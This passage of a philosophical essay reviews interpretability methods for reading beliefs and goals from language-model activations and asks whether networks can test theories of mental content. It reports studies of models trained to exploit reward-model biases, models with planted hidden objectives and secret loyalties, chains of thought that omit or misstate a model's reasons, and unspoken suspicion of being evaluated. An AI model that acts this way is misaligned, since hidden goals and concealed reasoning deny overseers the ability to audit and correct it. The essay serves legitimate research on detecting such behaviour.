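*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides later evidence about what sparse autoencoders miss. The researchers asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known biases in the network that scored its answers. Giving the agent a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained it only on general text, which probably contributed to the failure, since earlier agents had succeeded with one trained on the misaligned model's own data. Work on sparse autoencoders continues, with a new variant in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*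 (2026).

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI built this into its o1 system in 2024. Since the steps are already in sentences and may include goals and probabilities, an accurate chain of thought would come close to being a thought log. If researchers could trust it, they wouldn't need to test what any activation correlates with or does.

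Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' chains of thought often give false reasons for their answers. Chalmers adds that a chain of thought probably leaves out important attitudes even when everything in it is true. If a model doesn't normally reason in writing, a chain of thought we ask it to write afterwards played no part in its decision.

In a simple example of an omission, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after showing it a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The reward evidently affected its choice, but nobody could have learned this from what it wrote. The researchers warn that the result is sensitive to small changes in the set-up and that they could not reproduce it with the publicly available version of the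 model.

### Answering questions about activations

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can train a second model to describe the first one's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. They instructed a model to behave in a certain way, for example to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained the second model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant was using. The right answers were easy to supply because they followed from the instructions.

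In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting nearby words from activations. Users can ask these models, which they call activation oracles, about any attitude. For instance, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated.

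Karvonen and colleagues tested the accuracy of oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the models. In another test, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. These are good tests because the researchers know the secrets, which don't appear in readable form in the text. But the oracle still missed most of the secret words, and on one of the three kinds of secret it did worse than the best method that relied on conversation alone.

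Other researchers have had more trouble with these methods. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and trained model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

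A question can also suggest its own answer. If we ask an oracle whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes this seem likely. And because the training answers come from instructions, an oracle's report of a goal may mean only that the activations resemble those of a model instructed to act as if it had that goal.

### Descriptions without questions

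Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, don't need a question. One language model turns a vector of activations into a few short paragraphs of English, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that text. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. They measure success by

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

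The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average vector.

This score measures how much information about the activations a description preserves, not how well it describes what they represent. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text and scored about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens instead of a description scored 0.64, so much of the variant's score could come from quotation. The standard version quoted an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens, and the variant's results on other tests showed little sign of harm from quotation so far.

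The descriptions read like reports of thoughts partly because the researchers began by training the models to imitate summaries written by Claude, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. They did this because the models initially produced nonsense, and they admit that it introduces unknown biases.

Many of the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading were false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. To test whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, rearranged them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only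 slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited the descriptions to test whether the model uses what they describe. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that it usually ends with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the autoencoder's description of the model's activations and made matching changes elsewhere. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

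They used the same technique on the model that gave even numbers for a reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't mention the answer it produced. The model behaved as we would expect if it now believed that even numbers earn a penalty instead of a reward. But the experiment doesn't show that the activations have parts corresponding to the parts of the sentence. The describing model might find "even" and "reward" in the activations and infer how they fit together. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some compositional structure in tests with word analogies, which is encouraging but doesn't settle how well the method handles whole sentences.

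Descriptions of what a model believes about its own situation are harder to check. Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should affect its suspicion. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers added activations associated with being tested. Making the evaluations more realistic tended to reduce these mentions, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

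In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5 per cent of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing, which supports Chalmers's point that written reasoning is incomplete. But a model whose descriptions indicate suspicion in 20 per cent of conversations isn't necessarily 20 per cent confident that it is being tested, so the method can't yet supply the "credence 0.8" in Chalmers's chess log.

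### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for something simpler than sentences. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

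Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first vector would change the second. Averaging over a thousand texts separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it happens to produce in one context. Applying J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then the model's usual output step to the model's activations gives a ranked list of words.

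For example, the researchers had a model complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method selects representations by their effects on output, and these experiments show that the model also uses them to compute answers it hasn't yet written.

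The representations the lens finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on what a model can report. The researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into the part the lens picks out, which made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance, and the rest. When they swapped the first part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

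These results suggest a principled way to keep a log short, by recording only what the model can report and reason with. But such a log would omit information the model uses in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the representations that the lens identifies. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

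The lens also produces only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear in the list without showing how the model connects them. Propositional probes might help, since they can find which concepts go together, but so far they work for only a few chosen relations and would need to be extended first.

### Whether propositions are the right unit

The Spanish passage also raises a doubt about thought logging. Suppose two networks both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and both advise tourists to visit it there. A log might credit each with the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But one network has only learned what follows the words "Eiffel Tower", while the other can also answer correctly when asked which famous tower is in Paris. A critic could conclude that propositions are the wrong unit for networks and that researchers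 should describe mechanisms instead, because two networks credited with the same belief can still behave differently elsewhere.

The same is true of people, though. Ana believes it is raining because she hears drumming on the roof, and her neighbour believes it because he read the forecast. If they both learned that the drumming came from a sprinkler, Ana might change her mind while he didn't. We can still say that they share a belief, and that this belief explains why they both take umbrellas.

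Chalmers proposes two additions to a thought log to account for such differences. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, which would distinguish Ana from her neighbour. Mechanism logging would record the internal mechanisms responsible for an attitude, which would distinguish the two networks. He also points out that a system can have propositional attitudes even if nothing in its basic design corresponds to belief or desire. Attitudes can still capture what different mechanisms have in common, as with the two chess programs that each give up a queen to win.

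This is a good reply to the claim that propositions are useless for describing networks, but it requires giving up the idea that a log of propositions would be enough to predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations. For the Spanish passage, it is unclear which proposition the log should contain. After the replacement, the model answered questions as if the passage were in French but continued it as if it were in Spanish. An entry naming either language would predict only one of these behaviors. To predict both, the log would also have to record which tasks each representation affects.

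| Method | Open-endedness | Propositional structure | Coverage of attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing and fact editing | Low, because researchers choose each fact | Researchers supply the whole sentence | Belief only |
| Propositional probes | Limited to chosen kinds of items and relations | Yes, by finding which items go together | Belief-like states, without separating belief from supposition |
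| Sparse autoencoders | High, but with gaps | Mostly single concepts | Possibly a few, such as uncertainty |
| Written chains of thought | High, but limited to what the model writes | Full sentences | Any the model reports, though reports may be false or incomplete |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | Any question, but someone has to ask it | Full sentences, which a second model composes | Any a user asks about, though many answers are hard to check |
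| Natural language autoencoders | High, with no question needed | Full sentences, which a second model composes | Any in principle, but no reliable credences |
| Jacobian lens | Any concept with a one-token name | None, only a list of words | Attitudes appear only as further words in the list |

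## Whether AI systems can test theories of content

To read a thought off a network's activations, researchers have to assume something about what gives an activation its meaning. Chalmers claims that AI will in turn at least be a great testbed for psychosemantic theories, and that new ideas about how to interpret AI systems may lead to new insights about content. He says little to support these claims, but the case for them is easy to make.

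### What researchers can do with a network

Researchers can record from every unit in a neural network, set one unit to a chosen value while leaving the rest alone, and retrain the network on different data. Jörg-Peter Ewert couldn't do the equivalent with his toads. When he moved strips of cardboard past them, he could record from only some of the cells in their midbrains, and he couldn't set just one cell to a chosen value or rerun the toads' evolution with different prey.

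Researchers know a neural network's structure and all its weights, and can calculate every activation for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly, and intervene anywhere in the network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that researchers can also measure, replicate and manipulate a model's training history, unlike the history of a brain.

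Teleosemantics makes a system's content depend on its history, while many use-based theories make it depend only on what the system does now. Philosophers have had to argue about this using imaginary cases such as Swampman, but engineers can train a network, retrain it with one thing changed, and even produce two internally identical networks with different histories.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can know everything about a network at the lowest level and still not understand how it works. This makes networks hard to interpret but well suited to testing theories of content, which are supposed to explain how the low-level facts determine what a system represents.

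### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a network controls a robot arm. In training, it sees only red squares and blue circles, and it earns a reward for picking up the red squares. One of its internal states, R, becomes active whenever it sees a red square. Researchers then show it red circles and blue squares for the first time. R is active for anything red, and the arm picks up the red circles and leaves the blue squares. What did R represent during training?

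On an informational theory, this depends on which objects count. If half the objects in training were red squares, R carried one bit of information about colour and one bit about shape. If all four kinds of object are equally common afterwards, R carries one bit about colour and none about shape. So a theory based on current correlations implies that R's meaning changed when the researchers changed the objects, even though nothing in the network changed. A more plausible theory counts what R would correlate with in a wider range of situations. On that theory, R meant red all along, but the theory needs a rule for which situations to include.

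A use-based theory also implies that R meant red, since R makes the arm reach for red things and would have made it reach for red circles in training if there had been any.

According to teleosemantics, what a network represents may depend on what its trainers reward it for. One team might reward its network for picking up squares, and another might reward its network for picking up red things. If the two features always occur together, and the networks see the same objects and start with the same weights, they earn the same rewards and end up identical.

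| Theory | R in the network rewarded for squares | R in the network rewarded for red things |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, counting only training | Red and square equally | Red and square equally |
| Informational, counting a wider range of situations | Red | Red |
| Use-based | Red | Red |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Square | Red |
| Neander's teleosemantics | Red | Red |

On Millikan's theory, R's content presumably depends on what had to be true for picking up the object to succeed. For the first network, the object had to be square, just as the frog's prey had to be food, so R misrepresents red circles. On Neander's theory, R's content depends on the sensitivity that training favoured. Only colour ever affected R, so R means red in both networks.

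The experiment is a problem for a theory based only on correlations in training, which can't explain why the arm later treats red circles and blue squares differently. But the experiment can't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, because the two networks are identical and so will respond in the same way to every future test.

The same is true of a network that was never trained. If a tiny network had 20 connections that could each take only two values, engineers who picked the values at random would need about a million tries, on average, to get a particular combination. They could build a real counterpart of Swampman this way and predict everything it would do without deciding whether its states had content.

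Researchers have run experiments much like the one with the robot arm. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify some of these pictures, chosen so that two features always went together and either was enough to give the right answer. They then trained probes to read each feature from the networks' activations. When colour and shape went together, the probes could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture went together, they could read shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training was also easier to read from an untrained network.

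In some layers, the probes read the less favoured feature worse than they did in an untrained network, even though that feature predicted the right answer perfectly. So we can't assume that training gives a network a representation of everything that reliably goes with success. This fits Neander's question about which sensitivity training favoured, though Millikan can reply that a state's content needn't be the property that triggers it. But networks don't always favour one feature over another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), when features were always present or absent together, very small networks tended to represent them separately, in directions at right angles.

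Hermann and Lampinen measured only which features probes could decode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which features an agent used. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour evidently guided its behaviour more than shape did.

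### The agents that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

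The agent sometimes gets the coin because it is in the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Theories of content differ on what this agent wants. According to Papineau's theory, a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. This suggests that the agent wants the coin, because getting the coin earned the reward. Stalnaker's principle suggests that it wants to move right, if we assume it has no false beliefs about where the coin is. But we could also say that it wants the coin and believes that the coin is always further to the right. To rule this out, researchers would need to know whether the part of the network that chooses the agent's moves registers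 the coin.

The agent's goal might also be to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so "moving right" describes its goal better than "reaching the wall".

However, the critic, a different part of the system, seems to favour the wall. The critic estimates how much reward is to come, while the actor chooses moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimates were highest just before the agent passed through it. A theory that assigns one goal to the whole agent therefore needs a reason to count one part and not the other. A use-based theory provides a good reason to count the actor, because the critic's estimates guide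 training but don't select the agent's moves.

The agents were much better at pursuing the coin when they were retrained with it in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, reports that agents also went to the coin wherever it was if its position in training varied only within the last fifth of each level. Small changes in an agent's training history can therefore have a large effect on its goal, and a theory of content should explain why.

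Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them, although it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it had already collected. This resembles the frog snapping at pellets. The agent is wrong about the pictures if its state means "key", but not if the state means "something that looks like a key".

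An agent that pursues the wrong goal differs from one that has no goal, and Langosco and colleagues offer a way to tell them apart. They compare how probable an agent's path τ would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were just following a fixed rule. If the first probability is higher, they treat the system as having a goal and work out how probable each goal R is:

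P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

In a small grid where every possible goal was to reach a particular square, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a system that had memorised its steps and got lost when it started somewhere else.

This version of interpretationism is precise enough to test. But it works partly because the list of possible goals leaves out the absurd ones that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, such as avoiding whatever the agent actually does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say how probable each goal is before seeing what the agent does.

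### Objectives planted in language models

The coin agents learned a goal that nobody intended, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective, then had four teams look for it without telling them what it was. The objective was to exploit biases in the networks that score models' answers, as in the earlier example of chocolate in recipes. Three of the four teams found it.

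The experimenters knew what they had trained the model to do, so they could check the teams' answers. People who interpret activations can rarely do this. The result is good evidence that such investigations can uncover something real. But the coin agents show that a system can learn a different goal from the one it was trained on. Marks and colleagues had partly ruled this out by showing that the model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

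It doesn't show what the model's states represent. The model might aim for high scores, or to write text of the kind it has learned that scoring networks prefer. It would put chocolate in recipes either way, and a team that reported either aim would presumably have counted as successful. Teams could also find clues in the training data, which is evidence about the model's history and not directly about its internal states. A theory on which content doesn't depend on history could be consistent with all these results and still describe the objective differently.

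Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent that investigated them had more success with those trained on synthetic documents than with those trained on examples of the behaviour.

These models could help test theories of content because researchers can compare models that behave similarly but were trained differently. If content depends on training, two models with the same secret loyalty might represent it differently. The results so far don't show that they do, since some models may just hide their behaviour better than others. The agent's most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts, so they revealed more about the tested models' behaviour than about what their internal states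 represent.

### The lack of an independent record

The most serious objection to the testbed argument is that nobody has a record of what a network's states represent. Chalmers worries that researchers often don't know enough about the world to train a probe, but even if they knew everything about the world and the network, they would still lack this record. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* asks whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. We could show the model bald dogs and fluffy slippers and record every activation. If it responded to the slippers, one theorist could say that it correctly represents fluffy things, and another could say that it mistakes slippers for dogs. It seems neither theory could ever be refuted.

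The best reply is that we can judge theories by the explanations and predictions they support. Physicists had no list of the true properties of electrons either, but they could test their theories' predictions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) propose a similar standard for the related problem of how to divide a network into parts. They say researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

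The coin agents show how this could work for content. If an agent wants to reach the coin and can recognise it, it should turn towards the coin when it sees it. If it wants to reach the wall, it should stop there. If it wants to move right, it should go through. Only the last prediction was correct, so a theory that assigns either of the other goals has to explain the failure, for example by adding a false belief. Its defenders can always do this, but if they need a new belief for each experiment, while a rival theory predicts the results in advance, we have good reason to prefer the rival.

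Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, which strengthens this reply. They say an explanation should match what happens at each stage inside a network, not just its outputs. Suppose we explain the robot arm's behaviour by saying that the network detects a square and then decides to pick it up. If no stage responds to squares as such, the explanation fails this standard even if it has predicted every movement so far.

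But the reply has limits. When two contents lead to exactly the same predictions, as with rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, no experiment will favour one of them. A network's history adds nothing to our predictions once we know its present state in full, so the case for a historical theory has to rest on what the theory explains, such as why the network is in that state. An explanation can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network. If there is also no single correct way to assign content, the test may show which description is most useful without showing that a unique content exists.

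### Methods that assume part of the answer

Probes test whether a state carries information, and interventions test whether the system uses that information. Most theories of content require both. Researchers who find a state that passes both tests and conclude that it represents something have therefore applied those theories rather than tested them.

Interpretability methods also depend on researchers' assumptions. Training a probe to detect politicians requires choosing examples of people who aren't politicians, and Beckmann and Queloz warn that with the wrong examples, the probe may learn to detect anything political, or just people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once and that each has its own direction in activation space.

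A method may even create the pattern that researchers are looking for. Beckmann and Queloz took the directions that Nanda and colleagues' probes had found for the 64 Othello squares and plotted them in two dimensions. The result looked like an Othello board, with neighbouring squares close together. This seems to be good evidence for a theory based on structural correspondence, but some of the pattern may come from the method, because Li and colleagues had seen a weaker, more jumbled version of the board even with probes they had trained on random transformations of the moves. Beckmann and Queloz also note that they haven't shown that the network uses this arrangement.

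The reply to this objection is that every science depends on assumptions in this way, and that an assumption doesn't guarantee the result. For example, linear probes for disc colour failed in Othello-GPT, which led researchers to discover that the model represents whose discs they are. Another example is the random transformations, which showed how much of a pattern the method could produce by itself.

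A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. Suppose a second state in the robot arm's network tracks shape, but changing it has no effect on the arm. A purely informational theory implies that the state represents shape, while a use-based theory implies that it represents nothing. We can then ask whether saying that it represents shape helps explain anything the network does.

This reply works well for disputes among theories that appeal to information, use or function, but it doesn't help with a theory such as Mendelovici's, which bases content on consciousness. No probe or intervention tests for consciousness, so she could accept every result in this section and deny that any of them concerns original content.

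### From networks to people

Even a clear result about networks might reveal nothing about human beliefs. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly, because both are simple enough for researchers to study closely, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from it. The wider world is noisy and open-ended, unlike Othello. They also find that language models differ from people because they run many kinds of mechanism in parallel, from crude shortcuts to something like a grasp of principles.

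The comparison with fruit flies makes the objection clearer. Biologists can learn about human genes from flies partly because flies and people inherited much of the same machinery from common ancestors. Networks share no ancestor with people, so any similarity between them needs separate evidence.

Chalmers accepts that many principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems, but he expects the principle linking belief, desire and action to hold, because it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. He considers whether belief might depend on undiscovered details of human psychology, but thinks our word "belief" is less human-centred than that, since we would be willing to apply it to Martians.

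How much the objection matters depends on what a theory claims. A complete theory has to cover every system, so one clear failure with a network would refute it. Suppose a theory implied that the coin agent always wants whatever earned it a reward, and this explained nothing about the agent's behaviour. Its defenders could limit the theory to humans, but it would then be only partial. Success is less informative, because the coin agent has no thoughts about democracy. A theory that works for the agent has passed a test, but we would still have little reason to expect it to work for people who do have such thoughts.

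### What philosophers have learned from networks so far

Most philosophers who write about interpretability have used theories of content to assess experiments, rather than experiments to assess theories. Williams and colleagues describe one productive exchange. After Levinstein and Herrmann criticised early attempts to find beliefs with probes, Marks and Tegmark built better sets of statements, partly in response. They also changed the activations along the direction their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed their four standards for belief. The experiments became better tests of belief, but no one questioned the philosophers' requirement that a belief must affect behaviour.

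Williams and colleagues also use the distinction between vehicle and content to clear up a confusion in AI research, where "feature" can mean either part of a network or the property it detects. This helps researchers, but philosophers already had the distinction.

Beckmann and Queloz come closer to learning something about content from networks. They argue that a language model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so helps it predict the next word, so its grasp of its input depends entirely on the output it has to produce. They compare this to the American philosopher John Dewey's view that the test of an idea is in its consequences. If they are right, use is in a sense prior to information in these systems, since training preserves information only where it improves the output. Hermann and Lampinen's results are a partial exception, because they could still decode features irrelevant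 to the task using probes, though less well than before training.

Networks also raise the question of whether very weak activations have content, which philosophers had less reason to ask about single cells. According to a leading hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If two directions are 88 degrees apart, activating one fully also activates the other to about 3.5 per cent, since cos 88° ≈ 0.035. When a model processes text about cats, its direction for the Eiffel Tower might therefore be faintly active. We could call this a very slight misrepresentation, or say that such a weak activation has no content. Beckmann and Queloz explain that later parts of the network can filter out weak activations. On a use-based theory, an activation that the network filters out has no content, whereas an informational theory would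 need an extra rule about how strong an activation must be to have content.
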